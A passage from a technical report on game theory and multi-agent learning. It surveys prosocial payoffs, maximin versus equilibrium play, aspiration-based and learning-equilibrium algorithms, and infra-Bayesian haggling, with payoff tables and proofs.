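Narrowing the set of partners further might help. Lauffer and colleagues mention a 2025 project by Chaudhary and colleagues that also encountered self-sabotage and restricted its hostile partners to those a generative model could produce. If such a model rarely produced hare hunters, the learner could hunt stag with little risk, but it would be unprepared for the hare hunters it did meet.

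### Caring about the partner's payoff

An earlier proposal changes what the learner wants instead of what it expects. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied agents that maximize

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × partner's payoff.

A selfish agent has α = 0, and one with α = 1/2 cares equally about both payoffs.

Suppose Alice cares about Bob in this way in the stag hunt used here. If Bob hunts hare, he gets 3 whatever she does. If he hunts stag, he gets 4 if she joins him and nothing if she doesn't. Caring about Bob gives her an extra reason to hunt stag but none to hunt hare. Her threshold falls from 3/4 to 3(1 − α)/4, which is 3/8 when α is 1/2. Once α is above 1/3, the threshold is below 1/2, and she would hunt stag with a partner equally likely to hunt either animal.

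Whether this works in other games depends on who suffers more from a mismatch. Let h be the payoff to each player for hunting stag together and m the payoff for hunting hare together. In a mismatch, the stag hunter gets g and the hare hunter gets c. If h is greater than c and m is greater than g, so that both matching outcomes are equilibria, the threshold is

(m − g − α(c − g)) / (h + m − c − g).

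Caring about the partner lowers this threshold, widening the range of beliefs that lead to stag, exactly when c is greater than g, meaning that the stag hunter does worse than the hare hunter in a mismatch. Caring would make no difference if both did equally badly, and would make stag less attractive if the hare hunter did worse. Peysakhovich and Lerer's definition of a generalized stag hunt guarantees that c is greater than g, and they prove that the set of starting beliefs from which both players come to hunt stag then grows with either player's α.

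Caring about the partner's payoff also affects a player who considers every possible partner. Hare is completely safe for a selfish hunter. But a hunter with α = 1/2 values hunting hare while her partner waits for a stag at only 1.5, the average of 3 and 0, and she values hunting stag alone at 1.5 too. If she can randomize, her maximin strategy is to hunt stag with probability 3/8.

One caring player can sometimes lead a selfish one to cooperate. Suppose Alice and Bob both start 65% sure that the other will hunt stag, and give this estimate as much weight as ten rounds of experience. If both are selfish, both hunt hare and their estimates fall. If Alice has α = 1/2, she hunts stag, and after four rounds Bob's estimate has risen to 75% and he joins her. By then Alice's estimate has dropped to 46%, still above her threshold. If they had started at 50%, Alice would have switched to hare after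 four rounds, before Bob was convinced.

Peysakhovich and Lerer found a similar effect in simulations with agents that gradually shift their action probabilities towards actions with higher payoffs. Selfish pairs often failed to hunt stag when hunting it alone carried a large penalty. Making one agent weigh both payoffs equally improved the results almost as much as doing so for both. The change also helped in several grid games and an Atari game, though it didn't guarantee success. The selfish partner usually cooperated as well, so the other agent's own payoff also tended to rise.

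This depends on cooperation being an equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice would always cooperate if α = 1/2, but a selfish Bob would do best by defecting, which would leave her with nothing.

In larger groups, the benefit of making agents prosocial depended on who was connected to whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five agents each choose one action for all the stag hunts they played with their neighbours. When four agents were connected only to a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the outcome. When all five were connected to each other, even several prosocial agents might not help.

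The same was true of a five-player game based on the minimum-effort experiments. Each agent earned a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. If the multiple is 2 and the agents choose independently, a selfish agent should raise its effort to the next level only if each of the other four is at least 84% likely to choose at least that level. The threshold is still 74% for an agent that gives equal weight to its own payoff and the group's average, because working harder than the lowest-effort member doesn't help the others.

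## When playing safe does no harm

Cautious players in the three games earn less than they would by cooperating, but incautious players often fail to cooperate too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, self-interested players defect anyway, so caution doesn't lower their payoffs. In the pub game, two players who toss coins do no worse than in the mixed equilibrium. In some games with more than two actions, two cautious players earn more than they would in any equilibrium.

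### Cautious players against equilibrium players

In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) ask whether people who treat every situation as a contest harm themselves when both sides could gain. An argument from the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman suggests that they do. They argued that a firm that doesn't act as if it were maximizing profit goes out of business, so rules that sacrifice payoffs should die out.

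To test this argument, Hargreaves Heap and Seven consider a population with two types of player. Maximin players always use their maximin strategy, and Nash players always play their part in an equilibrium, whichever type they meet. Suppose two maximin players earn more together than two Nash players do, and a maximin player earns at least as much as a Nash player when they meet. Maximin players then earn more on average, as long as both types meet their own kind equally often.

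One of the paper's examples is a symmetric game with three actions.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| y | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| z | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

The maximin strategy never uses x, which earns nothing against z. It uses y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. On average, this earns 5.5 if the other player chooses x or z and 6.5 if the other chooses y, so it guarantees an average of at least 5.5. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each. Every action then earns 5.75 on average, so neither player can gain by changing.

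| Average payoff | Against a maximin player | Against a Nash player |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin player | 6.125 | 5.75 |
| Nash player | 5.625 | 5.75 |

If a share s of the population are maximin players and everyone meets at random, maximin players average 5.75 + 0.375s and Nash players average 5.75 − 0.125s. The maximin players therefore do better in any mixed population, including one with only a few Nash players. A few maximin players in a population of Nash players would match the others against Nash players and do better against each other, so their numbers could grow.

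Maximin players do well here because they choose y two and a half times as often as Nash players do. They choose it because it guarantees them at least 4, but it also benefits their partners. Two maximin players earn more than they would in equilibrium, but much less than the 8 each they would earn if they cooperated by always choosing y. If both did that, either could get 9 by switching to x.

Maximin players' success also depends on who else is in the population. A player who always chose y would average 7.625 against maximin players, more than they earn against each other, and could spread among them. The paper has another three-action game in which a maximin player gets 8 while an opponent who plays the best response to it gets only 7, but the players in that example can't randomize. If they could, and the payoffs were ordinary numerical ones, two maximin players would average 4.5 each,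 less than the 5 each gets in the equilibrium Hargreaves Heap and Seven use for comparison.

Caution can also help when players would otherwise rely on each other too much. In a version of one of the paper's economic models, Alice and Bob share a system that is worth 1 to each of them if it survives. Each can buy protection that works with probability x at a cost of x², and the system survives if either player's protection works. In equilibrium, each counts on the other and chooses x = 1/3, which leaves each with about 0.44. A cautious player assumes that the other will do nothing and chooses x = 1/2, so two cautious players get 0.5 each. But if protection cost half as much, both cautious players would buy complete protection, although only one of them needs to. They would still get 0.5 each, less than the 0.625 each would get in an equilibrium where both choose 1/2.

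Cautious players also spend less on weapons in the paper's model of an arms race. In this model, players divide their resources between weapons and production, and the better-armed player takes a larger share of the total output. A cautious player expects her opponent to spend everything on weapons, so the only output to divide would be her own. She therefore spends about 41% of her resources on weapons, compared with 50% in equilibrium. When both players are cautious, they produce more and both end up better off.

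### Changing the payoffs without changing the best responses

The harm done by playing safe can depend on payoffs that don't affect anyone's best response. Suppose a sponsor of the stag hunt pays Alice 4 whenever Bob hunts hare, and pays Bob 4 whenever Alice does.

| Stag hunt with payments | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 4 | 7, 7 |

Alice receives the payment whichever animal she hunts, so it can't affect which choice is better for her. Hunting stag still earns her 1 more than hunting hare if Bob hunts stag, and 3 less if he hunts hare. Both equilibria therefore remain, and she still needs to be more than 75% sure that Bob will hunt stag before stag has the higher expected payoff. But the payment changes her worst cases. Stag now guarantees her 4 and hare only 3, so her maximin strategy is to hunt stag.

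More generally, if u(a, b) is Alice's payoff when she chooses a and Bob chooses b, adding any amount h(b) that depends only on his action leaves her best responses unchanged:

u′(a, b) = u(a, b) + h(b).

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that, for any equilibrium of a finite two-player game, such changes can make mutual caution at least as good for both players as that equilibrium. The proof starts with an action of Alice's that is a best response to Bob's equilibrium strategy. It then adjusts her payoffs so that this action earns her equilibrium payoff whatever Bob does. The adjustments average zero when Bob plays his equilibrium strategy, so her equilibrium payoff stays the same. The action now guarantees her that payoff, and no strategy can guarantee more, because none earns more against Bob's equilibrium strategy. The same adjustment works for Bob.

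The theorem applies to one selected equilibrium, and the adjustments may make another equilibrium more attractive. In the stag hunt with payments, two cautious players hunt stag and get 4 each, although they would now get 7 each by hunting hare together.

Smaller payments don't solve this problem. If the sponsor pays any amount k from 0 to 4, the maximin strategy is to hunt stag with probability k/4. But hunting stag together is the better equilibrium only if k is below 1, and at those payments cautious players hunt stag less than a quarter of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, no payment of this kind would make a cautious player cooperate, because defecting would still earn 1 more whatever the other player did.

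### Why a third action matters

Hargreaves Heap and Seven also prove that in a two-by-two game, mutual maximin play is never better for both players than every equilibrium. So no change to the payoffs of the dilemma, the stag hunt or the pub game could give maximin play this advantage.

In the game of chicken, playing safe is better for both players than one of the three equilibria, but not the other two. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get nothing. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Swerving is the maximin choice, and two cautious drivers do better than in the mixed equilibrium, where each gets about 1.33 on average. In the other two equilibria, only one driver swerves, and the driver who goes straight gets 4.

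Giving one player a third action can be enough to make mutual maximin play better for both players than every equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, two maximin players get about 2.33 each, while the only equilibrium gives one player 1.5 and the other 2. Whenever both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, there is an open set of games in which mutual maximin play gives both players strictly more than every equilibrium. The result still holds after any small enough change to the payoffs of a game in that set.

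The opposite result is just as robust, and it needs only two actions per player. To see how often each result occurs, Hargreaves Heap and Seven counted all 60,480 distinct symmetric games with three actions in which each player ranks the nine outcomes without ties. They considered only strategies that don't randomize. A third of these games have exactly one equilibrium in such strategies. In those games, the maximin outcome was the equilibrium 73% of the time, better for both players than the equilibrium 4% of the time, and worse for both 23% of the time. They conclude that neither rule is better in every game, but when the outcomes differed, the equilibrium was better about six times as often.

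*Smart Transformations* (2015) compares maximin with another cautious rule, minimizing the largest possible regret, in repeated plays of symmetric two-by-two games. Against maximin players, regret minimizers averaged 6.65 and other maximin players averaged 6.47. Against regret minimizers, other regret minimizers averaged 6.63 and maximin players averaged 6.46. Regret minimizers did better against both types of opponent, so maximin is not necessarily the most successful cautious rule.

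All of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's comparisons are with equilibria of a single round. If the x, y and z game is repeated and γ is at least about 0.31, two players could both keep choosing y and get 8 each, by threatening to switch to their one-round equilibrium strategies after any departure. More generally, if mutual maximin play gives both players more than their guarantees, the folk theorem implies that patient players can get the same payoffs in an equilibrium of the repeated game. Cautious play therefore can't do better than every equilibrium when patient players meet repeatedly.

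### Unprofitable games

In some games, the equilibrium pays no more than the players could guarantee themselves. The economist John Harsanyi called such games unprofitable, and in 1964 he discussed this example:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Up | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Alice: Down | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, Alice chooses Up with probability 4/5 and Bob chooses Left or Right with equal probability, which gives her 1.5 on average and him 1.6. But Alice can guarantee herself an average of 1.5 by choosing Up with probability 1/4, and Bob can guarantee himself an average of 1.6 by choosing Left with probability 2/5. Alice's equilibrium strategy gives her no more than this in equilibrium, and it is riskier because she would average only 0.4 if Bob always chose Right. Bob would lose nothing by doing so, since both his actions give him 1.6 on average against her equilibrium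 strategy.

Harsanyi argued that maximin was the rational choice in games like this. Aumann (1985) discussed a similar game in *On the Non-transferable Utility Value*. In a passage that Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote, he found it hard to see why players would use their equilibrium strategies in it. But a player who expects the other to play maximin can do better by not playing maximin. If Bob expects Alice to choose Down three quarters of the time, he should always choose Left, which earns him 3.25 on average. If she foresees that, she should choose Up and get 3.

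Guarantees that match an equilibrium payoff are common in small games. In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2011) considers two-by-two games in which neither player has a dominated action and a player's two actions never pay the same against the same action by the other player. He proves that if a player's maximin strategy in such a game involves randomizing, it guarantees as much as that player gets in some equilibrium. The pub game is an example. It isn't unprofitable, though, because both players get more than their guarantees in the equilibria where they meet. If the maximin strategy is a single action, the guarantee may be lower than every equilibrium payoff. In one of Tennenholtz's examples, the guarantee is 50 and the only equilibrium pays 52.

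In experiments, people often follow neither rule. *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games* (Morgan and Sefton, 2002) tested two games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game. The results supported the doubts about equilibrium play, but not the claim that people would play maximin instead. A later experiment, *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, let participants choose the probabilities of their two actions directly. Their choices were again far from both predictions, but on average they fitted a model in which people make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones.

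Caution was more common when people played against a computer that used its equilibrium strategy. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, found that more participants in an unprofitable game fitted the cautious strategy than the equilibrium strategy. Both strategies earn the same on average against such an opponent, so participants lost nothing by playing safe.

### What caution buys

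Caution protects a player from opponents who are hostile, mistaken or unpredictable. Tennenholtz thinks this is especially useful for software agents, whose designers can't assume that other programs will work properly or choose rationally. In one of his examples, many agents each send a message along one of two lines. One line is up to twice as fast as the other, and the agents on a line share its value equally. An agent gives up little by playing safe here. By choosing the slower line slightly more often, it can guarantee itself at least about 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff, however the others divide themselves.

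Maximin also requires less information and computation than equilibrium play. To work out an equilibrium, Alice needs to know Bob's payoffs as well as her own. A computer can find a maximin strategy efficiently in any finite two-player game, whereas nobody knows an efficient way to find an equilibrium in all such games.

Cautious players also don't have to agree on an equilibrium. Each of a player's maximin strategies secures the guarantee, whatever the other player does. Players who use equilibrium strategies can get less than their guarantees when they have different equilibria in mind, as when Alice and Bob each go to their own favourite pub.

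## Learning rules that aim above the safe payoff

A learner that always plays its maximin strategy is safe, but it never finds out whether the other player would cooperate. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that meet two demands. The learner's long-run average payoff should not fall below its maximin payoff, and the learner should reach a Pareto-efficient outcome with a willing partner. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) calls these demands security and efficiency.

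A learner can guarantee itself the safe payoff and still aim above it, because the guarantee applies only to the long run. A patient learner can therefore use some early rounds to test whether its partner will cooperate.

A learner can easily guarantee its safe payoff because doing so requires nothing of its partner, but an efficient outcome needs a willing partner, so a theory of efficient learning must include a definition of "willing". *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two possible opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. One copies the learner's first move forever and the other does the opposite forever, so no learning rule is guaranteed to do well against both.

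Rob Powers and colleagues dealt with this by setting a different standard for each kind of partner. Under their criterion, a learner must earn nearly the best possible payoff against a chosen class of opponents and nearly the maximin payoff against everyone else. When two copies of the learner play each other, they must reach an efficient outcome that gives each at least its maximin payoff. Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019) adopt this criterion in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*.

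### Starting with high demands

Crandall and Goodrich study a learner that sees only its own actions and payoffs. It has an aspiration, the payoff it currently demands, and follows a simple rule that Karandikar and colleagues first proposed for a few two-by-two games:

1. Start with a high aspiration, such as the highest payoff in the game.
2. If the last payoff was at least as high as the aspiration, repeat the last action. Otherwise, pick an action at random.
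3. After each round, move the aspiration slightly towards the payoff just received.

If α is the aspiration and r the latest payoff, the third step is

α ← λα + (1 − λ)r,

where λ is a number just below 1. The learners in *Infra-Bayesian haggling* also lower their demands over time, but they work with hypotheses about the other player, and this learner has none.

Suppose Alice and Bob both use the rule in the dilemma, with λ = 0.99 and starting aspirations of 3. If both defect in the first round, they get 1 each, their aspirations fall to 2.98, and both choose again at random. If Alice then defects while Bob cooperates, she gets 3 and will defect again. Bob gets 0, his aspiration falls to 2.95, and he chooses at random again.

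While both aspirations are above 2, no outcome satisfies both players. Their payoffs average about 1.4 each, which brings their aspirations down to 2 after roughly 95 rounds. Mutual cooperation would then satisfy both. Starting from mutual defection, they take 8 rounds on average to find it by chance, and then they repeat it forever, because a payoff of 2 always meets an aspiration of 2 or less. They could miss it if their aspirations fell to 1 first, since mutual defection would then satisfy both. But after 50 rounds of searching, their aspirations would still be around 1.7, and the chance that they haven't found cooperation by then is about 0.3%.

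The learners must start with high aspirations, because if both began at 0.9 and happened to defect in the first round, each would be satisfied with a payoff of 1 and they would never stop defecting.

In the stag hunt, learners whose aspirations start at 4 are satisfied only when they hunt stag together. They have a one in four chance of doing so each round, and their aspirations would take about 69 rounds to fall to the value of a hare. So they are almost certain to end up hunting stag, although neither has any reason to trust the other.

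Crandall and Goodrich's simulations included a harsher stag hunt, in which two stag hunters each got 100, two hare hunters each got 50, and a lone stag hunter lost 125. Pairs of aspiration learners settled on stag, while pairs using Q-learning, a no-regret algorithm called Exp3, or a variant of Q-learning called WoLF-PHC settled on hare.

### What can go wrong with aspirations

Crandall and Goodrich prove that every two-player game has a range of aspirations within which two such learners very probably settle on a nearly efficient outcome, if λ is close enough to 1. They don't prove that the learners' aspirations will enter this range. In one of their test games, starting with the highest demands leads to the wrong outcome:

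| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88, 50 | 88, 25 |
| B | 25, 100 | 100, 75 |

Both players would do best at B and b. But if both players' aspirations start at 100, the row player's falls to 88 before the column player's falls to 75. The row player is then content with A, whatever the column player does, and stops trying B, so the column player can get only 50.

The learners also can't take turns, because each settles on a single action. In the pub game they end up at the same pub every evening. In another test game, taking turns would have earned each player 50 on average, but the aspiration learners never settled and averaged about 33. Crandall and Goodrich still count that result as efficient, because their definition compares it only with outcomes in which nobody alternates.

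The basic rule is also not secure. An opponent can exploit it by giving the learner high payoffs for a while, which raises the learner's aspiration and makes it dissatisfied with its maximin action. The learner then starts experimenting again, and the opponent can punish its experiments. In one zero-sum game, the learner could guarantee itself 2, but another action yielded 1.8 as long as the opponent cooperated. Once the learner's aspiration had dropped to 1.8, it could settle for that action permanently. The opponent in this example has access to the learner's aspiration and next move. WoLF-PHC had access to neither, but it also learned to exploit the rule when λ was 0.99, though not when λ was 0.999.

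Crandall and Goodrich's improved version, SALT, starts with a period of random play to estimate its highest payoff and its maximin payoff. It occasionally resets its aspiration, favouring values that led to high average payoffs in the past. If the new aspiration is no higher than its maximin payoff, SALT plays its maximin action until the next reset.

With suitable settings, SALT is provably secure against every opponent, but the theorem covers only the payoff that a single action can guarantee. In the pub game that payoff is 1, whereas tossing a coin guarantees 1.5. In simulations, SALT also reaches efficient outcomes with a copy of itself in most games.

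Pradelski and Young's trial-and-error rule favours the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. A content player usually repeats its action but occasionally tries another, and it switches only if the trial pays more. If its payoff drops and stays low without any change in its own action, it becomes discontent and picks actions at random, and it is more likely to settle on one that pays well. Because a content player tests changes on its own, the rule leads to an equilibrium of the single round. In most stag hunts this is hunting stag together, but in the prisoner's dilemma it is mutual defection. Aspiration learners can escape mutual defection because they compare a payoff with their demand, not with what another action would have earned.

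### Choosing a learning rule strategically

A player might do better by not using the aspiration rule. When Alice and Bob both use it in the pub game, each is equally likely to end up with the higher payoff, so each can expect about 2.5 per evening. If Bob's program instead always goes to the Bell, Alice's aspiration eventually falls to 2, she joins him there, and he gets 3. But if Alice's program also ignores the rule and always goes to the Anchor, both get 1.

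Brafman and Tennenholtz treat the choice of an algorithm as a move in a game between designers. Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither designer could gain by changing only their own algorithm. This must hold for every possible payoff table, since the players don't know the table at the start. In an efficient learning equilibrium, the players also reach the payoffs of some one-round Nash equilibrium quickly, and any departure soon stops being profitable. "Quickly" means that the number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the number of actions and the required precision.

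Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such an equilibrium exists if the players can see each other's actions and payoffs. Their algorithm first tries every combination of actions in a fixed order. In the dilemma this takes four rounds, with one player choosing cooperate, cooperate, defect, defect and the other alternating between the two actions. Both players then know the payoff table, so they compute the same one-round equilibrium and play it from then on.

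If one player departs from this plan, the other switches to minimizing that player's payoff. The punisher may not know the whole table yet, so it assumes that every untried combination would leave the other player with nothing. Either the punishment is as harsh as expected, or the punisher discovers a new payoff. The number of payoffs is limited, so the punishment soon works.

"Efficient" here refers to speed. In the dilemma, the algorithm leads to permanent defection, the only equilibrium of the one-round game. A second version aims for the highest total payoff and lets players pay each other so that both get at least their maximin payoffs. This version leads to mutual cooperation in the dilemma.

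Neither version works in general if players can't see each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz show this with two games that look identical to the first player:

| First game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 0 | 0, 100 |
| Down | 5, −100 | 1, 500 |

| Second game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

The first game's only equilibrium is Down and Right, and the second's is Up and Left. In the second game, the second player can act as if it were the first game. The first player can't tell the difference, so the two play Down and Right, which raises the second player's payoff from 9 to 10 and cuts the first player's from 6 to 1.

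### Learning tit-for-tat

In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft, Clifton and Riché consider learners that people deploy to act for them in an unfamiliar environment. The people agree in advance on a welfare function, which combines both sides' payoffs into a single score. Each learner then tries to maximize this score and punishes the other learner for doing anything else.

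Clifton and Riché's main theorem assumes that each learner can check whether the other is following the agreed method. The learners divide time into blocks. If the other complied throughout the previous block, a learner spends the first part of the new block improving its cooperative policy and the rest using it. If the other deviated, the learner spends the block learning and applying a punishment, then returns to cooperation. They prove that two such learners are in equilibrium and reach at least a local maximum of the welfare function.

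The proof assumes that punishment leaves each side worse off than cooperation, that the learners estimate both policies accurately enough, and that early events have no permanent effect. Clifton and Riché consider the last assumption unrealistic for real-world agents.

Learning tit-for-tat is designed for cases where a learner can't check the other player's method. The learner builds two models of the other player's recent behaviour. One assumes that the other player has been learning to maximize welfare, and the other fits that player's moves as closely as possible. If the second model explains the moves clearly better, the learner punishes the other player.

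In the repeated dilemma, two copies learned to cooperate, while a copy and an ordinary learner ended up defecting against each other. The researchers also tested the method in a game where two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 for any coin it collects but loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of the player's colour. Two copies learned to collect only their own coins. These results took a lot of tuning, partly because a partner who took a different but equally good route to a coin could look like a defector.

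When learning tit-for-tat played the coin game against an ordinary learner, its punishment made the ordinary learner do worse than it would have with another ordinary learner. But learning tit-for-tat also earned very little. Its punishment policy minimizes the other player's payoff and ignores its own, so the method doesn't satisfy the demand for security. In the pub game too, the strategy that punishes Alice most can leave Bob with less than he could guarantee himself.

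### Agreeing on what to maximize

An obvious objection is that the two sides must agree on a welfare function before their learners can cooperate, and reasonable functions can favor different outcomes. In the pub game, the payoffs sum to 5 at either pub, so by that measure it doesn't matter where they meet. Another common function, the Nash welfare, multiplies the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If each would get 1.5 without one, always meeting at the Anchor scores 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while taking turns scores 1 × 1 = 1. If Alice's learner maximizes the sum by always going to the Anchor and Bob's maximizes the Nash welfare by taking turns, each will treat the other as departing from the plan and punish it.

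Even a shared function may not be enough. Two learners that both maximize the sum of their payoffs could still choose different pubs. They could also disagree about facts, such as whether a threat is a bluff, and end up in a conflict that is bad for both.

Clifton and Riché reply that the people deploying the learners can settle these questions beforehand, even without knowing the environment. A function defines the learners' goal even in unforeseen situations, and both sides have an interest in avoiding a breakdown. If they can't agree fully, they might agree only on a bargaining procedure for the most important encounters. Clifton and Riché also suggest designing learners that can bargain over the function themselves, but leave this to future work, along with the problem of players who misreport their payoffs.

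If the two sides can agree on all this, they could also build a single program to act for both. But separate programs would keep any one party from having sole control, and one faulty program wouldn't bring down the whole system.

The choice of function also affects whether an agreement is stable. Tossou and colleagues give this variant of the dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1.8 |
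| Defect | 1.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

The highest total payoff, 1.9, comes when the first player cooperates and the second defects. The first player then gets 0.1, less than the 0.3 it could guarantee by defecting, so no threat could make it accept this outcome. A payment of 0.85 from the second player could solve the problem by leaving both with 0.95.

For games without payments, Tossou and colleagues recommend the egalitarian solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their maximin payoffs. Here, the players take turns exploiting each other almost equally often, and each averages a little over 0.92. In the pub game, the egalitarian solution is to alternate between the pubs, and in this report's usual dilemma it is mutual cooperation.

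Tossou and colleagues prove that two copies of their algorithm can learn this solution even if payoffs vary randomly around unknown averages. After T rounds, each player's total shortfall grows at most roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), and no algorithm can do substantially better. Cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

Learning is slow because a tiny difference in payoffs can change which outcome is fair. Suppose the first player gets 0.5 whatever happens. The fair outcome is then the best one for the second player, which might give that player 1. But if one combination of actions gives each player slightly more than 0.5, fairness requires playing that one, and the second player loses almost half its payoff. The players have to try the combinations many times to find out which case they are in.

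The designers tell the algorithm whether it faces a copy of itself or an arbitrary opponent, so it does not have to work out whether its partner is willing to cooperate. Against an arbitrary opponent, it aims only for the maximin payoff.

Crandall (2014), in *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, makes the egalitarian solution one option among several. His learner chooses from a short list of strategies for the whole game and learns which ones yield high payoffs. Some aim for a particular outcome and punish departures from it, others go along with the partner's preferred outcome, and one is the maximin strategy. The maximin strategy guarantees the full maximin payoff, but whether the learner gets that payoff depends on how it chooses from the list.

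### Joining an established group

Learners that cooperate well with each other may still fail to cooperate with a newcomer. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) considers a population whose members all have low external regret against any partner. Any two members also do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium, meaning a one-round Nash equilibrium such that no other is better for both players. A newcomer who knows only these two facts about the population can't count on cooperating with its members.

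The difficulty is that members may rely on private conventions. In one of the paper's examples, members don't know each other's payoffs at first, so each uses its opening moves to announce its own in code. They then play the equilibrium that their convention prescribes for those payoffs. If a partner's opening moves don't fit the code, a member switches permanently to multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm. A newcomer that is willing to cooperate may still trigger this switch because it never learned the code.

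A newcomer can get the missing information by watching members play each other, if it also learns their payoffs. Learning to copy their behaviour for a whole game would take far too many observations, because a member's next move may depend on everything that has happened so far. If each player has two actions, ten rounds can unfold in more than a million ways. Loftin and colleagues show that the newcomer needs far fewer observations if it imitates members only until the average play is close to an efficient equilibrium. It then commits to a strategy that gives a low-regret partner reason either to continue as before or to switch to something even better for the partner.

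This method depends on both the members' low regret and their ability to cooperate with each other. If they had low regret but often reached poor outcomes together, the newcomer might not learn how to do better even from unlimited observations. Low regret also limits what the population can achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma, its members must defect in almost every round, so a newcomer that learns to fit in perfectly will defect too.

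## Infra-Bayesian haggling

Kosoy has proposed a way for robust learners to earn more than the maximin payoff without giving up their guarantee. Each learner first acts on its most favourable hypothesis about the other players, and turns to a less favourable one only when their play refutes the first. Its demands start high and come down, like those of the aspiration learners, and Kosoy calls the process haggling. In *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Hanna Gábor develops the idea from a draft of Kosoy's. She proves a guarantee for a single learner and argues informally that two such learners will usually reach a Pareto-efficient outcome.

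### The algorithm

Each learner has a finite list of hypotheses about the other players and a prior over that list. The lists and priors may differ from one learner to the next. A learner knows its own payoffs but doesn't need to know anyone else's. It repeats five steps:

1. Find the hypotheses that fit everything observed so far.
2. Keep only those with the highest value.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their prior probabilities.
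4. Work out the best policy under that hypothesis.
5. Follow the policy until an observation refutes the hypothesis, then return to step 1.

The vacuous hypothesis, ⊤, is on every list, so the learner never runs out.

Suppose Alice plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with these four hypotheses. The values are for a very patient player.

| Alice's hypothesis about Bob | Her best policy | Value |
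|---|---|---|
| He always cooperates | defect | 3 |
| He never defects twice in a row | defect | 2 |
| He plays tit-for-tat | cooperate | 2 |
| He may do anything (⊤) | defect | 1 |

Under the second hypothesis, Bob can at worst alternate between defecting and cooperating. A player who always defects then gets 1 and 3 in turn, so the hypothesis is worth 2.

If Bob plays tit-for-tat, Alice starts by defecting and earns 3. In the second round Bob copies her defection, which refutes the first hypothesis. The next two hypotheses are tied. If she picks the wrong one, she defects again in the third round, and Bob's second defection in a row refutes that hypothesis too. She now acts on the tit-for-tat hypothesis. She cooperates in the fourth round, gets 0 because Bob is still copying her last defection, and earns 2 in every round from then on. In total, she earns 3 less than if she had cooperated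 from the start.

Alice can pick the hypothesis with the highest value and still guard against the worst case, because each value is already the worst-case payoff under its hypothesis. Either she gets at least about that value, or she loses a limited amount before Bob's moves refute the hypothesis.

If Alice were also cautious about the choice of hypothesis, she would always defect. ⊤ allows everything that the other hypotheses allow, so the worst case over the whole list is the worst case under ⊤. Being optimistic within a hypothesis would also fail, because no observation could correct mistaken optimism, as with Littman's Friend learner.

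### What a hypothesis can describe

The algorithm requires sharp hypotheses, Gábor's term for hypotheses that a single move can refute. A sharp hypothesis has a finite number of states, including a starting state. For each state and each action by the learner, it specifies which moves the others could make. The learner's action and the others' moves then determine the next state. For example, the hypothesis "Bob never defects twice in a row" needs two states. In the first he may do anything, and in the second, which follows a defection, he can only cooperate.

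Sharp hypotheses contain no probabilities, so they describe random behaviour badly. If Bob defects at random in one round out of ten, the closest sharp description is that he repeats a cycle of nine cooperations and one defection, but his actual moves would soon contradict this.

The hypotheses must also be resettable, meaning that from any state the learner has some policy that eventually leads back to the starting state. This excludes traps, though Gábor notes that weaker conditions would be enough.

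### The guarantee for a single learner

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* states in Proposition 1 that if one of a learner's hypotheses, h, is true of the other players, then as γ approaches 1 the learner's average payoff is at least the value of h, however the others behave within the limits of h.

The proof concerns how much a learner can lose while acting on false hypotheses. Suppose the list has m hypotheses with at most N states each, and let R be the gap between the learner's best and worst payoffs. Until something refutes the current hypothesis, play moves among its states. There are at most N of them, so a long stretch of play must keep revisiting states and consists mostly of cycles that begin and end in the same state.

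Over a cycle, the learner earns about the value of its current hypothesis or more. If it earned less, the other players could repeat the same moves forever without contradicting the hypothesis, and the learner's average would stay below the value. That is impossible, because the value is defined as the lowest average the hypothesis allows. The current hypothesis also has at least as high a value as h, a hypothesis that no observation can refute.

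At most N + 1 rounds per hypothesis fall outside this argument, and the learner loses at most R in each. A further small loss arises because a cycle may begin somewhere other than the starting state. Resettability limits that loss, since the learner can get back to the start within N rounds. Adding everything up gives

average payoff ≥ V(h) − 3(1 − γ)mN²R.

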